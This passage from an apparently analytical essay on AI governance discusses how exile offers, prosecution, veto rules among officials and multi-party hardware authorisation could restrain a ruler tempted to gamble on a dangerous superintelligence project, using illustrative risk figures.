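In 2018 Krcmaric listed Syria's Bashar al-Assad among the rulers who preferred to cling to power, along with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who refused several offers of sanctuary and died in the 2011 war. But Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024. His flight counts against Krcmaric's prediction more than his reasoning, because a ruler may still have a safe exit if his host is powerful enough, and Russia has little reason to give in to the Western pressure that moved Nigeria.

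Doubts about exile can greatly increase the risk a ruler will accept in an AI gamble. In the earlier example, a comfortable exile worth half as much as power lowered the highest risk of catastrophe an endangered ruler would accept from 80% to 40%. If he sees an even chance that his host will later hand him over, and regards prison as no better than catastrophe, that limit rises to 60%. Exile affects only his fear of losing power, so it would do little to restrain a ruler who wants a longer life or credit for superintelligence.

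### Whether safe exits encourage abuse

One objection to safe exits is that a ruler who can always go into exile has less reason not to kill his opponents. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), supports this with the finding that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He attributes the drop to their wish to keep exile available. Prosecution thus seems to discourage leaders from committing a first atrocity, while giving those who have already committed one a reason to fight on.

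These effects can be roughly compared. Suppose that without prosecution ten rulers would commit atrocities and each would fight a civil war for four years, making 40 years of war. If prosecution reduced the number of rulers to two but doubled the length of their wars, there would be 16 years of war. On these assumptions, prosecution does more good than harm if it deters more than half of the rulers. The fivefold estimate implies that it deters 80%, but that estimate rests on a comparison of two periods that differed in many other ways. A review of Krcmaric's later book in the Foreign Service Journal (2021) likewise predicts longer civil wars that may be less violent.

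In a race for superintelligence, the threat of later punishment does little to deter a ruler. If he succeeds, he may be too powerful for any court to try, and if he fails, there may be no one left alive to try him. A single gamble could also do more harm than all the wars in Krcmaric's data. Offering a guilty ruler safety before he launches a superintelligence could therefore be justified, even if the same offer would be wrong in an ordinary civil war.

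If foreign governments paid rulers to abandon dangerous AI projects, some rulers could start projects just to get the money. Governments could reduce this risk by offering refuge without money, and by offering it on the same terms to rulers who have no such project. They would also have to convince the ruler that later governments would keep the promise of refuge, which is harder after what happened to Taylor.

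### People who must consent

Requiring other people's consent can stop a ruler who still wants to launch despite every threat and offer. If several officials must all agree, the project goes ahead only if the most cautious of them accepts the risk. Under majority rule, the official with the median tolerance for risk decides.

How cautious they are depends on what would happen to them if the ruler fell. Suppose he has an 80% chance of being overthrown, a successful launch would remove that risk, and a failed launch would kill them all. The table uses the invented weights from earlier: a loss of 10 for leaving office safely, about 27 for the usual mix of fates after forcible removal, and 60 for death in office.

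| What the official expects if the ruler falls | His average loss without a launch | Highest risk of catastrophe he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The same fate as the ruler | 22 | 36% |
| A safe retirement | 8 | 13% |
| The same post under the successor | 0 | none |

An official who would share the ruler's fate accepts the same risk as the ruler, so ten such officials would restrain him no more than one would. In this example, a minister who could serve the next government has nothing to gain from the launch and would refuse it.

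This fits Weeks's finding that civilian regimes with powerful elites, who could remove a leader and carry on without him, were no more belligerent than democracies. It also suggests that the officials who control an AI project should have independent careers or constituencies. Officers who want the technology for themselves may press a cautious ruler to proceed, as a junta may do in war.

A power to dismiss the leader can speed the project up, unlike a power to block a launch, which can only slow it down. In an earlier example, a secure ruler accepted a risk of 34% instead of 5% because his colleagues might remove him for falling behind a rival. But the power to block is useless if the official who uses it loses his job, as Bethmann Hollweg probably would have in January 1917.

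Requiring several officials to consent to a launch can also catch mistakes. Suppose each of three officials has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous launch to be safe. The chance that all three are wrong is under 3% if they judge independently, but still 30% if they all rely on the same misleading briefing. A legislature has the same weakness, as when the Reichstag backed the army's judgment on submarines without seeing the warnings. Those who must consent to a launch therefore need their own access to the engineers and the test results.

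Some recent proposals could use hardware to enforce this kind of authority. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need regular cryptographic authorisation to keep working and cannot train new models without explicit permission. They intend this mainly to stop smuggling and unauthorised computing. But if permission required signatures from several institutions, no ruler or company head could start a training run alone, though a ruler who controlled all the institutions could still order them to sign.

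They also mention joint off-switches, which would let states together disable a dangerous project. Such a switch would work whatever the ruler wanted, because a foreign government would have no reason to share his fears of a coup. But a ruler who wanted AI to guard him would be unlikely to accept one, because it would give a rival the means to switch off his protection.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to help outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. The cartel would spread authority beyond any single government, but its main purpose is to make military systems visible to other states. A ruler's domestic surveillance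 system might pass as civilian and escape the rules.

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 gives outside auditors a smaller role. An auditor who can only report a danger depends on someone else to stop the launch.

Any ruler who wants to launch has a reason to fill such posts with people who would fall with him. Foreign governments can rarely choose his officials, but they may offer refuge to any who refuse to go along. An engineer or minister with no atrocities on his record is easier to shelter than the ruler, since courts are unlikely to demand his return.
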